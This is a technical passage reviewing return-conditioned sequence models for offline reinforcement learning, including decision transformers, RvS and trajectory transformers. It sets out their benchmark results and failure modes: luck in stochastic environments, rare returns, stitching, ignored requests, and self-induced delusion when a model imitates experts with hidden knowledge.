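Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random network of 20 points joined by one-way links. The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal point, so a higher return means a shorter path. They trained the model on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, so the training data contained no deliberate attempts to reach the goal.

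The model isn't given the length of the shortest possible path, so in this example it also predicts the return-to-go. At each point, the program multiplies the model's probability for a path of *k* steps by (11 − *k*)¹⁰ and samples from the result. This strongly favors short paths, since the factor is about 110 times as large for three steps as for six. But if the model assigns zero probability to a three-step path from the current point, that probability stays at zero.

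The generated paths were nearly as short as possible. In 15.8% of cases, the path did not occur in any single random walk, so the model must have joined pieces of different walks.

The predictor supplies the possible lengths and the extra factor optimizes over them, as in Kumar and colleagues' two equations. Chen and colleagues left this factor out of their other experiments and chose the targets by hand. They used an expert's return for most robot tasks, and about five times the best return in the data for two of the Atari games.

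### The original results

In their main test, Chen and colleagues used D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots. They chose three robots that walk or run, with three datasets for each: one from a mediocre policy, one from the training history of a mediocre agent, and one that mixed mediocre and expert behavior. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and plain imitation of all the data averaged 46.4. Conservative Q-learning, a leading value-based method that underestimates the value of its policy to avoid being misled by gaps in the data, averaged 63.9.

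The decision transformer's lead over conservative Q-learning did not last. Chen and colleagues had copied the conservative Q-learning scores from that method's original paper, and D4RL had since released a corrected version of the data. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, point out that scores from the two versions aren't comparable. When they ran conservative Q-learning on the new version, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, report 77.6 for it. The decision transformer still has a large lead over plain imitation.

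For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded while another agent was learning. They scaled the scores so that 100 equals a professional human player's score.

| Game | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Imitating everything | Imitating the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
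| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

On Qbert, the decision transformer did no better than plain imitation, and conservative Q-learning scored nearly seven times as high as the decision transformer. The decision transformer's Breakout score varied widely across only three runs, with a standard deviation of 97.5. On Seaquest, every method scored far below human level.

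The decision transformer's advantage was clearest when reward came late. In the Key-to-Door task, the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross a second room, and open a door in the third. Random behavior succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.3%. The gain is far larger than the commuters' in the earlier example, probably because the agent's own moves almost entirely determine the outcome and conditioning applies to each move.

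### Is it more than copying the best episodes?

A simpler way to condition on a high return is to throw away the bad episodes and imitate the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this with the best 10%, 25% and 40% of the data. On eight robot datasets, imitating the best 10% had an average score of 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the decision transformer. In Key-to-Door, imitating only the successful episodes worked 95.1% of the time, again almost the same as the decision transformer.

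This agreement is expected, since the two methods approach the same policy when data is plentiful. Emmons and colleagues found direct evidence that a return-conditioned network imitates a particular group of demonstrations. They trained one on a mixture of mediocre and expert walking, then varied the requested return. The network could reproduce either group but nothing in between. Requesting 100 produced a return of about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105.

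The two methods differ when data is scarce. On Atari, imitating only the best 10% of episodes worked much worse than imitating all of them, because so few examples remained (see the table). The decision transformer can still learn how the game works from weak episodes. Emmons and colleagues saw a similar effect with a small set of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen, where keeping only the top 10% cut imitation's score from 65 to 4.

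### How much does the transformer matter?

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a plain network with two hidden layers that receives only the current state and the desired outcome. They call this family of methods RvS, for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. The table gives their average scores on three groups of D4RL tasks: walking and running robots, including some datasets of purely random behavior; a four-legged robot that has to find its way through mazes; and the kitchen.

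| | Locomotion | Mazes | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating everything | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Imitating the best episodes | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | not tested |
| RvS, given a return | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| RvS, given a goal | not tested | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63.0 | 50.6 | 48.2 |

The simple network nearly matched the transformer on locomotion and beat it in the mazes. The content of the request mattered more than the type of network. Giving the location of the goal instead of a return doubled the maze score and raised the kitchen score from 1 to 54. The comparison somewhat favors goals, because the user must know which state earns the reward. The conservative Q-learning scores for the mazes and the kitchen are published ones, and when Emmons and colleagues tried to reproduce them, they got only 11.4 and 18.9.

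A simple network needs careful design and tuning. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they just appended the command to the state, so they used the command to multiply signals inside the network, which makes the output depend more on the command. Kumar and colleagues also used multiplication. Emmons and colleagues found that appending the command is enough if the network is wide and its regularization, which limits overfitting, is tuned to the task.

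Their tests did not include Atari, where the transformer's memory seems to help. When Chen and colleagues reduced the decision transformer's input to a single time step, its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and its Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that the model uses earlier moves to identify which of the many policies in the data it should continue.

### Predicting whole plans

The decision transformer outputs one action at a time and does not predict what will happen next. Janner and colleagues' trajectory transformer, which appeared in the same month, predicts states and rewards as well as actions. It divides the range of every measurement, such as the angle of a joint, into intervals and treats each interval as a word. If the desired final state is placed at the start of the sequence, the model can also generate a route to it.

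The trajectory transformer plans for high reward using beam search, a method that language software uses to find likely sentences. The program samples several likely continuations, keeps those with the highest total of reward so far and predicted return-to-go, extends them, and repeats. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. Because all the candidates come from the model's predictions, the search stays close to actions in the data.

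The better version of the trajectory transformer averaged 78.9 on the nine locomotion datasets, about the same as conservative Q-learning. In the mazes, where the robot gets no reward until it reaches the goal, predicted returns gave the search too little guidance. Janner and colleagues replaced them with values from implicit Q-learning, another value-based method. The combination averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for implicit Q-learning alone and 11.8 for the decision transformer. The trajectory transformer's main drawback is that choosing one action can take several seconds.

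Diffusion planners produce the whole plan at once. Developers train a network to identify random noise that they have added to recorded trajectories. To make a plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a trajectory emerges. Killingberg and Langseth (2026), in *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning*, describe three ways to condition such a model. A separate classifier can push each denoising step towards the desired outcome, or the network can take the outcome as an input. The third way, inpainting, fixes the known parts of the plan, such as the current state and the goal, and has the model fill in the rest.

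When the network takes the outcome as an input, designers can exaggerate its influence. They run the network with and without the desired outcome and extrapolate from the difference. Zheng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Flows for Generative Modeling and Decision Making*, write the target of this procedure as

q(plan)^(1−ω) × q(plan | outcome)^ω

At ω = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to q(plan) × P(outcome | plan)^ω, so a larger ω raises each plan's success rate to a higher power. For the commuters, ω = 2 would give cycling a probability of 68.4%, the same as conditioning a second time. Real models only approximate this target, and Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how well the necessary assumption holds in practice.

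Many of these planners predict only states, and a second network works out which action leads from the current state to the next one in the plan. Zheng and colleagues use this design with flow matching, a method related to diffusion that needs fewer steps to turn noise into a plan. It made planning ten times as fast with comparable results. Killingberg and Langseth extend the approach to discrete states, such as squares on a grid, by refining probabilities instead of noisy numbers.

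### Learning from new trials, and the position in 2026

The decision transformer learns only from old records. In 2022 Qinqing Zheng, Amy Zhang and Aditya Grover introduced the online decision transformer, which trains first on records and then on its own attempts. After each episode, the program labels the attempt with the return the agent actually obtained and adds it to the training data. The model outputs a probability distribution over actions, and a constraint keeps its entropy from falling too low, so the agent continues to explore. The online decision transformer therefore uses the same training loop as upside-down reinforcement learning, with a transformer as the model. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) analyzes these two methods together with Ghosh and colleagues' method, since all three repeatedly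 retrain on their own behavior.

Ghosh and colleagues' tasks give some idea of how much collecting new trials helps. Emmons and colleagues trained a goal-conditioned network once on random behavior, and it reached 62% of the goals on average. The original method, which collects new data as it learns, reached 58%. But results varied widely by task. Training once worked far better for opening a door and clearly worse for navigating between rooms.

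Return conditioning is now an established approach to offline reinforcement learning, but it has not replaced value-based methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives return conditioning one section in a chapter that begins with pessimism, the principle behind conservative Q-learning. Killingberg and Langseth present sequence models as an alternative to value-based methods, which they criticize for overestimating the value of actions that the data doesn't cover.

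The head-to-head scores above suggest when each approach is useful, but they are from 2021 and can't rank the best current systems. Value-based learning did better with purely random locomotion data, where conservative Q-learning averaged 10.1 and the decision transformer 3.9. Return conditioning did much better with delayed reward, and the best maze results came from using both. Almost all of these tests took place in environments with little or no randomness, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes, so they show little about how the methods perform when chance affects the outcome.

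## When does asking for a high return fail?

Return conditioning copies the actions taken in episodes that earned the requested return. This works badly if those returns came from luck, or if the data contains few or no such episodes. Some models also barely use the requested return. Researchers have addressed each of these problems with some success, but most of the fixes bring back an estimate of average returns, which return conditioning was meant to avoid.

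### A gamble that looks like good play

*You Can't Count on Luck* illustrates the problem of luck with a one-move game. The player has three actions, and players in the data chose each a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that sometimes pay but lose on average. One pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its other results must average −6.

Now suppose that someone requests a return of 1, the best average that any policy can achieve. All of the safe episodes earned exactly 1, and so did half of the episodes with this gamble. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned policy plays safe two thirds of the time and gambles the rest of the time. Its average return is

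2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The player loses points on average, even though one action guarantees the requested return. Conditioning removes the gambles that lost, which makes the policy optimistic, just as exact conditioning on optimality does. More data can't help because the prediction is already accurate. A third of the players who earned 1 did gamble. Requesting "at least 1" doesn't help either, because a threshold is only a proxy for reward and a winning gamble also meets it.

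A decision transformer trained on 100,000 random plays of this game achieved an average return of at most −0.02, whatever return was requested. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates average returns, earned the maximum return of 1.

### Which outcomes can a model reliably deliver?

The same paper proves exactly which requests are safe. It calls an outcome consistently achievable if the policy conditioned on it produces that outcome every time. With unlimited data and a perfect model that remembers the whole episode, this is true if and only if, at every step,

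P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, outcome)

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, learning how the episode ended must reveal nothing new about how chance events turned out. A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling game, because a gambler who earned 1 must have won the bet. "The player took the safe action" passes, because it describes only what the player did. In a deterministic environment every outcome passes, since the history already determines the next state.

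An earlier draft claimed that a policy needs only the current state. Another research group found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires the policy to have memory.

The paper's repair, ESPER, changes the labels on the training data. It works in three stages:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training pushes it to choose clusters that help a second network predict the agent's actions but don't help a third network predict the next state.
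2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned model trains on the usual data, with these averages in place of the returns that the episodes actually earned.

In the gambling game, the ideal clusters are the three actions. A winning gamble is then labeled −2.5 instead of 1, so a request for 1 produces only the safe action. In the original paper on upside-down reinforcement learning, Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected returns for stochastic environments.

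The method was tested on two larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it had a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The agent could win for certain by playing perfectly, or it could stack four pieces on the right and rely on the opponent failing to block them. Half of the training data came from players who always took the second approach. The other game was a short version of the puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear in random places and the agent earns 1 for building a tile worth 128. The table gives the best average return each method reached, out of a possible 1.

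| | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Return conditioning scored only 0.24 in Connect Four when a plain network replaced the transformer. In the game 2048, giving return conditioning twenty times as much data made no difference, as the theory predicts when luck causes the error.

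ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary because it trains networks against each other. Among several versions trained on the gambling game, those whose clusters revealed more about chance events performed worse. On deterministic tasks, each trajectory can have its own cluster, which makes ESPER the same as ordinary return conditioning. In tests on simulated walking robots, it scored about the same as the decision transformer.

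### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) objected in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER still conditions on a single number. If two groups in the data behave very differently but have the same average return, asking for that return produces a policy that blends their behavior. ESPER also doesn't account for randomness in the rewards themselves.

Yang and colleagues instead condition the policy on a code, a list of numbers that summarizes the rest of the episode. During training, a constraint keeps the code from containing any information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the history already provides. The code can therefore describe what the agent will do, but not whether it will be lucky. Earlier methods limited how much information the code held in total. Yang and colleagues point out that a limit strict enough to keep out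 information about luck also removes information about actions.

Once the model is trained, a separate search does the maximizing, as in GLAMOR. It draws many possible codes, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the policy's actual average return equals the estimate for its code. In their example, one action has a 1% chance of leading to a return of 100 but an average return of only 1, and another always returns 10. A model asked for a return of 100 takes the first action, while their method chooses the second.

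One test of this used two slot machines. The better machine pays 1 with probability 1 − *p*, and the worse one pays 1 with probability *p*, but the players in the data chose the better machine only a fraction *p* of the time. If *p* is 0.1, wins on the better machine make up 0.1 × 0.9 of all plays, and wins on the worse one make up 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so asking for a win splits the choices evenly between the machines. This raises the average reward from 0.18 to 0.5, but always choosing the better machine would earn 0.9. Return conditioning split evenly at every value of *p* tested, while the new method came close to the best possible result.

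On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways, the decision transformer did about as well as the new method when the data came from fairly good players. When most of the data was poor, the decision transformer did little better than plain imitation, while the new method still learned a reasonable policy.

### How much chance is too much?

The slot machine problem comes from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who used it to show that choosing a better request is not always possible. The only returns are 0 and 1, and requesting 0 would be worse. They also worked out how much randomness return conditioning can tolerate. Their result needs three quantities:

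- H is the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
- ε is the largest chance that any action has something other than its usual result.
- α is the share of episodes in the data that earned the requested return, taken from the starting state where this share is lowest.

If the request falls by the reward received at each step, as in a decision transformer, then with unlimited data

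requested return − actual average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If an episode has 10 steps, ε is 0.1%, and 10% of episodes earned the requested return, the average shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a maximum return of 10. If only 1% of episodes earned that return, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return. A little randomness does more damage when few episodes earned the requested return, because lucky episodes can make up a larger share of them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found problems where the shortfall is as large as this limit, up to a constant factor.

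If ε is zero, asking for the best possible return produces an optimal policy, provided that return occurs in the data from every starting state. The guarantee holds even if the starting state is random, so a robot in a predictable world could begin each episode in a different position.

These results apply to a model trained once. Upside-down reinforcement learning and the online decision transformer retrain repeatedly on their own attempts, so small errors could build up. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that in deterministic environments the repeated training converges to an optimal policy. The policy's success rate also changes continuously as one adds a little randomness to the environment. An environment close enough to deterministic therefore gives nearly optimal results after any fixed number of rounds.

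The proof covers an unlimited number of rounds only in special cases, such as when the deterministic environment has a single optimal policy. But if each new policy includes a little uniformly random behavior, the limit can be analyzed without these conditions. The online decision transformer's entropy constraint has a similar effect.

The policies are less stable than the success rates. From the second round on, an arbitrarily small change to a deterministic environment can make them jump. For example, suppose a command is impossible to fulfill, and a small change to the environment gives it a one-in-a-million chance of success. The few lucky episodes that fulfill it then completely determine what the model does when it receives that command. The success rate barely changes, because the command still almost always fails.

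The success rate can also change abruptly in environments with more randomness. Štrupl and colleagues give an example with two families of environments that change smoothly and meet at one stochastic environment. The success rate appears to jump at the meeting point, so an agent's performance there would be a poor guide to its performance in an almost identical environment. Their analysis covers only finite environments and assumes unlimited data and perfect learning.

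### Rare returns can require enormous datasets

Even when nothing is random, a model needs examples of the return it is asked to produce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic problem in which the better first action makes the highest returns possible, but the players in the data almost never earned them. Most players who earned a modest return had started with the worse action, so requesting a modest return favors that action.

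Asking for a high return favors the better option only when the requested return is more than half the maximum. Fewer than one in ten billion 20-step episodes earns that much, and the data needed grows exponentially with episode length.

A value-based method avoids this problem because it can add up the rewards of individual steps it has seen, without seeing a complete good episode. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the difference in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal in the middle of a plane. The data came from random walks that drifted towards one corner. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, very few walks had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned models never learned to get a positive total. When the reward rose gradually near the goal, these models performed well, though implicit Q-learning did better.

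Poor coverage of individual steps can also cause problems. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the dataset had only 25 human demonstrations, most of them good. The decision transformer beat two value-based methods, one of which was very unstable. The value-based methods improved with 5,000 demonstrations by an expert policy.

For a return that does occur in the data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the error from having a limited number of episodes. This part of the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They don't know whether that much data is necessary.

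### Why prediction doesn't join the good halves of two episodes

Offline reinforcement learning often has to combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show why return conditioning struggles with it. The following commute has the same structure as their example.

Some commuters live in a village. Half of them drive to the station and half drive along a country road. Those who drive to the station all take a slow bus from there, and everyone from the village arrives late. Other commuters live next to the station, take a fast train and arrive on time. A villager should drive to the station and take the train, but nobody in the data has done both.

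A model that is asked to be punctual in the village has no examples to draw on, since no villager was ever punctual. If it is asked to be late instead, it drives to the station half the time. Once there, it takes the bus, because the request is still for lateness.

Asking for a high return can fail because every action is labeled with the result of the whole episode. The villagers' drive to the station is labeled "late" because of the bus that came afterwards. A value-based method first learns from the people who live nearby that someone at the station can arrive on time, then uses this to raise its estimate of the value of the villagers' drive.

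Changing the request to "on time" at the station would help, because everyone who arrived on time from there took the train. A standard decision transformer wouldn't make this change, because it only adjusts the request by subtracting rewards. If its context still includes the village, it also gives the train a probability of zero whatever the request, because no commuter who started in the village ever took the train.

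Chen and colleagues' shortest-path model did join pieces of different walks, probably because the program chose a new, high return at every point.

In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. One group of trajectories in the data left the start, and another began elsewhere and reached the goal. A simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value-based methods by copying the first group until it came to an area where the second group headed for the goal. The decision transformer, which also used the history, failed completely. When the researchers added a group that left the start in the wrong direction, the simple network failed too. Its earlier success had depended on the most common behavior happening to lead the right way.

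Designers have since tried to give sequence models this ability. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two methods that choose the request automatically at each step. The Autotuned Decision Transformer (2023) uses values from implicit Q-learning, while Reinformer (2024) predicts a high return for the current state using regression that gives extra weight to high outcomes. At the station, such a prediction would correctly set the request to punctuality. In the village, though, a prediction based only on past returns would still be "late", so the first choice would remain a coin toss.

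QDT, another method from 2023, uses learned values to relabel the returns in the data. This addresses the cause more directly, because it could then label driving to the station as "on time".

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, trained a transformer to fill in missing parts of trajectories and to estimate the value of each action. To choose an action, their method, Doctor, samples several returns near the requested one, gets an action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the requested return.

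On three mazes that require stitching, Doctor scored 279.1 in total. A similar transformer without value estimates scored 89.0, and TD3+BC, a value-based method, scored 189.5. This is good evidence that adding value estimates helps. Pei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the final choice between actions, but they assume that the value estimates are already optimal, so they don't prove that their training can find the best combination of episodes.

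Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which removes information about chance, also falls short at stitching.

### Asking for more than anyone achieved

Users often want a model to do better than its data, so they request a higher return than any recorded episode earned. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two kinds of model. In one, Emmons and colleagues' plain networks, the actual return at first rose with the requested return, peaked near the best return in the data, and could then fall sharply. On one walking robot, the sharp fall occurred with data that contained few good episodes, but not with two better datasets.

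When the requested return is higher than any in the training data, that data doesn't determine how the network should respond. The network may output actions that resemble neither good nor bad play.

The decision transformer's performance held steady in the same tests. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was because it receives the return and the state as separate tokens, so its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar return. When they merged the two into a single token, the transformer followed the requested return more closely, but its performance also fell when the request was too high. The separate tokens may help explain why Chen and colleagues could request about five times the best return in the data for two Atari games without performance collapsing.

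The best return to request varies across datasets, so always avoiding high requests is not a reliable fix. For the simple network, it was 80% of the highest recorded return on one dataset and 100% on two others. Emmons and colleagues chose the percentage by running trials in the environment, which may be impossible when trials are expensive or dangerous.

To fix this, Nguyen and colleagues show the network good episodes more often during training. They also take the best 5% of episodes, raise their return labels above anything in the data, and train the network to output the same actions as before. This teaches the network to treat an impossible request much like a request for the best known behavior.

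In their tests on nine datasets, they always requested an expert's return. The repair raised the simple network's average score from 64.6 to 76.5 and the decision transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9. The largest change was on a dataset of mostly poor data from a running robot, where the simple network's score rose from −0.4 to 40.4. Conservative Q-learning still averaged higher, at 80.6.

The repair stops a request for a high return from doing harm, but it doesn't make the model achieve that return. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether and how a model can reliably do much better than its data.

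### When the model barely uses the request

The decision transformer stays steady because it can ignore a bad return request, but it can also ignore a reasonable one. If the last few moves already show how skilled the player is, the return adds little information, so the model can predict the recorded actions well without it.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested how closely several models' scores matched the returns requested. The requests ranged from very low to very high, with 30 episodes for each. The decision transformer missed the requested return by an average of 21.4 points on the D4RL scale. Its behavior on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, hardly changed with the request. Some of the error probably comes from missing data, since the tests included returns that are rare or absent in some of the datasets.

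Pei and colleagues saw the same lack of response in EpiCare, a simulation of medical treatment. When they raised the requested return from 40% to 80% of the highest return in the data, the decision transformer's treatment policy barely changed. Doctor became more aggressive, with better results for patients but more adverse events. Even at the 80% setting, it had 40% fewer adverse events than plain imitation.

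Doctor doesn't always hit its target, however. In one maze, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

Part of the problem may be how the transformer receives the requested return. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action, yet the decision transformer also processes all the earlier ones. They found that this redundancy can reduce performance. Their version gives the transformer only observations and actions, then uses the latest return-to-go to guide the final prediction. It needs less computation and scored significantly better than the original.

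Adding a value estimate can improve a model's scores without making its returns match the requested return more closely. Two earlier methods, QT and QCS, use a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions, to push the model towards better ones. Yang and Zhang found that these methods earn high returns but tend to do so whatever return is requested.

Q-ALIGN DT uses a critic to compare the actions a model chooses for different requested returns. During training, it raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount and checks how the critic's score for the chosen action changes. The model receives a penalty if a higher request leads to a lower-scoring action, or a lower request to a higher-scoring one. Pairs already in the right order have no effect. Because the penalty depends on the order of the scores, the method relies less on their exact values being right.

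| | Average error in following requests | Average score with a high request |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

These averages cover nine datasets from three simulated robots. Q-ALIGN DT's improvement comes partly from its critic and partly from a small convolution layer that combines information from neighboring positions in the sequence. Without that layer, the error on the three medium-quality datasets rose from 9.2 to 14.2, while the score stayed about the same.

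Yang and Zhang also used the requested return to control the robot's speed. They trained the model on ordinary HalfCheetah data, then gave it a new task, running at particular speeds, and changed only the requested return. The model earned −142.3 on average, compared with −764.6 for the decision transformer. Two of the methods trained directly on the new task earned −121.6 and −273.6.

The way Q-ALIGN DT trains its critic affects how far the model can move from its data. The critic's estimate of an action's value depends on which actions are assumed to follow. Yang and Zhang assume that the model continues with a somewhat higher requested return than the one in the data. They prove that without this increase, the critic learns values close to Q^π for the prior policy, which are the returns expected if the agent continues to act as people did in the data. If they raise the request above every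 return in the data, the critic learns the best values possible with actions that the data contains. In practice they use a moderate increase, because a large one can make training unstable.

If the data covers every possible action, asking for an extremely high return provably makes the model choose the action the critic scores highest. The model is then maximizing the critic's estimate rather than imitating people who earned a high return, so mistakes in that estimate can affect what it does.

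## Why does a model conditioned on success misjudge its own later actions?

Conditioning often fails because of luck, missing examples or ignored requests, but two errors remain even when a model predicts its training data perfectly. Both arise because the model learned from other people's actions and now generates its own. In auto-suggestive delusion, the model treats an action it has just generated as evidence about a hidden fact, as if someone who knew that fact had chosen the action. In predictor-policy incoherence, it chooses an action as if the people in the data would make all the later choices. More data of the same kind can't fix either error, because the model already predicts that data correctly.

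### Observing an action and taking it

Douglas and colleagues illustrate delusion with a stock trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so always profits. A model trains on records of the trades and profits, but the records omit what the trader knew. If rises and falls are equally common, the model correctly learns that the trader buys half the time and that a profit follows every trade.

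When the model itself trades, it has no information about the stock, so it buys or sells at random and makes a profit half the time. But it still predicts a profit after every trade, as if its own purchases, like the trader's, were a sign that the stock was about to rise.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the error to the difference between observing an action and intervening to take it. For someone who watches the trader buy, Bayes' rule gives

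P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) × P(rise) / P(buy) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

For someone who buys without the trader's knowledge,

P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = 0.5

The "do" marks an action whose choice didn't depend on the hidden fact. Such an action can still affect what happens next, but it isn't evidence about what was already true. Ordinary sequence prediction has no "do", so the model conditions on "buy" as the next item in the sequence, regardless of what produced it.

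A hidden fact that influences both the choice and the result is a confounder, like the short distance to the office that could have made the cyclists punctual. If the model's input includes that fact, the two calculations agree and the delusion disappears.

Asking for a good outcome can cause the same error. If large profits came mostly on days when the whole market rose, a model asked for a large profit will act as if the market is rising, even though the request can't make it rise. This resembles the optimism about gambles, except that here the chance event happened before the first action.

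### How a wrong guess reinforces itself

Delusion can get worse over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best paid out 75% of the time, and each of the others paid out 25% of the time. An expert who knew which machine was best played it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers gave a model these exact probabilities and had it imitate the expert without telling it which machine was best.

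Suppose each machine starts with a 20% chance of being the best, and the model first plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should lower machine 3's chance to 7.7%. But the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one. If the model counts its own choice as the expert's, this outweighs the loss, and machine 3's chance rises to 33%. Each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine.

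With θ as the hidden fact, *a* as the action and *o* as the result, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

The only difference is the factor P(*a* | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depends on the hidden fact.

With the first formula, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-play runs. With the second formula, it tried more machines early and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each of the three runs.

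Longer runs don't necessarily help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the same kind of problem for 2,000 plays. In some settings, the model that treated its own choices as the expert's repeated its first choice indefinitely, so it was right in only a fifth of episodes. In others it did as well as the expert, and a slight change in how reliable the expert or the feedback was could switch it from one result to the other. The problem was less severe when the expert made more mistakes, because each choice was weaker evidence.

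Swamy and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars had already seen models repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command. In simulated control tasks with hidden information, models trained only on demonstrations performed worse when they could use their history.

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of human drivers who slow down after hearing a forecast of ice, even when they can't see any. A model that imitates them without the forecast could take its own high speed as a sign that the road is clear. Vuorio and colleagues expect a large delusion when the expert's choices reveal more about the hidden fact than the environment's responses do. On an icy road, the drivers' speed reveals the forecast throughout the drive, but the ice may affect the car only on a few bends.

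### Training a model to discount its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. It needs an expert who can answer during training:

1. The program picks a hidden fact and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then draws its own action from those probabilities.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action.
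4. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model trains on predicting this response in the ordinary way.

The training histories then contain the model's own uninformed actions, so only the environment's responses give useful clues about the hidden fact, and with enough training the model learns to rely on them. The resulting policy is a form of Thompson sampling, in which the model draws one possible hidden fact and does what the expert would do if it were true.

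Recorded demonstrations can't simply replace the expert. If the trader in a record bought and the model sells, the record doesn't show what would have happened after a sale. Switching to a record that starts with a sale doesn't solve this, because that record may come from a day when the stock was about to fall. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence, and they leave learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

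Later work reduced the need for an expert. Swamy and colleagues proved that practice in the environment can be enough if the model can identify the hidden fact and recover from early mistakes. Vuorio and colleagues let the model explore, used that exploration to learn how the hidden fact affects the environment, and from this inferred the fact behind each demonstration. They also proved that demonstrations alone can suffice in theory, but the proof assumes infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations, each with a fixed hidden fact and with every state and action occurring infinitely often.

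### Choosing as if the crowd will finish the race

Predictor-policy incoherence can occur even when no fact about the world is hidden, as in Karwowski and Douglas's mountain race. Random runners win half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, so the conditioned runner takes the ridge only 40% of the time. Once there, this runner always avoids the branch to the chasm. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%.

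| | Random runners | Conditioned runner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the ridge | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoids the chasm if on the ridge | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Wins the prize | 62.5% | 85% | 100% |

A runner conditioned on success always chooses correctly at the second fork. At the first fork, it chooses worse than the crowd does, because that choice still depends on how often the crowd succeeds.

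The error grows with the number of good moves a plan needs in a row. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. A player conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always win after doing so. If the game had ten rounds and winning with diamonds took all ten, the conditioned player would start with a diamond only once in 257 games. It would win about half of all games, while the best policy would win every one.

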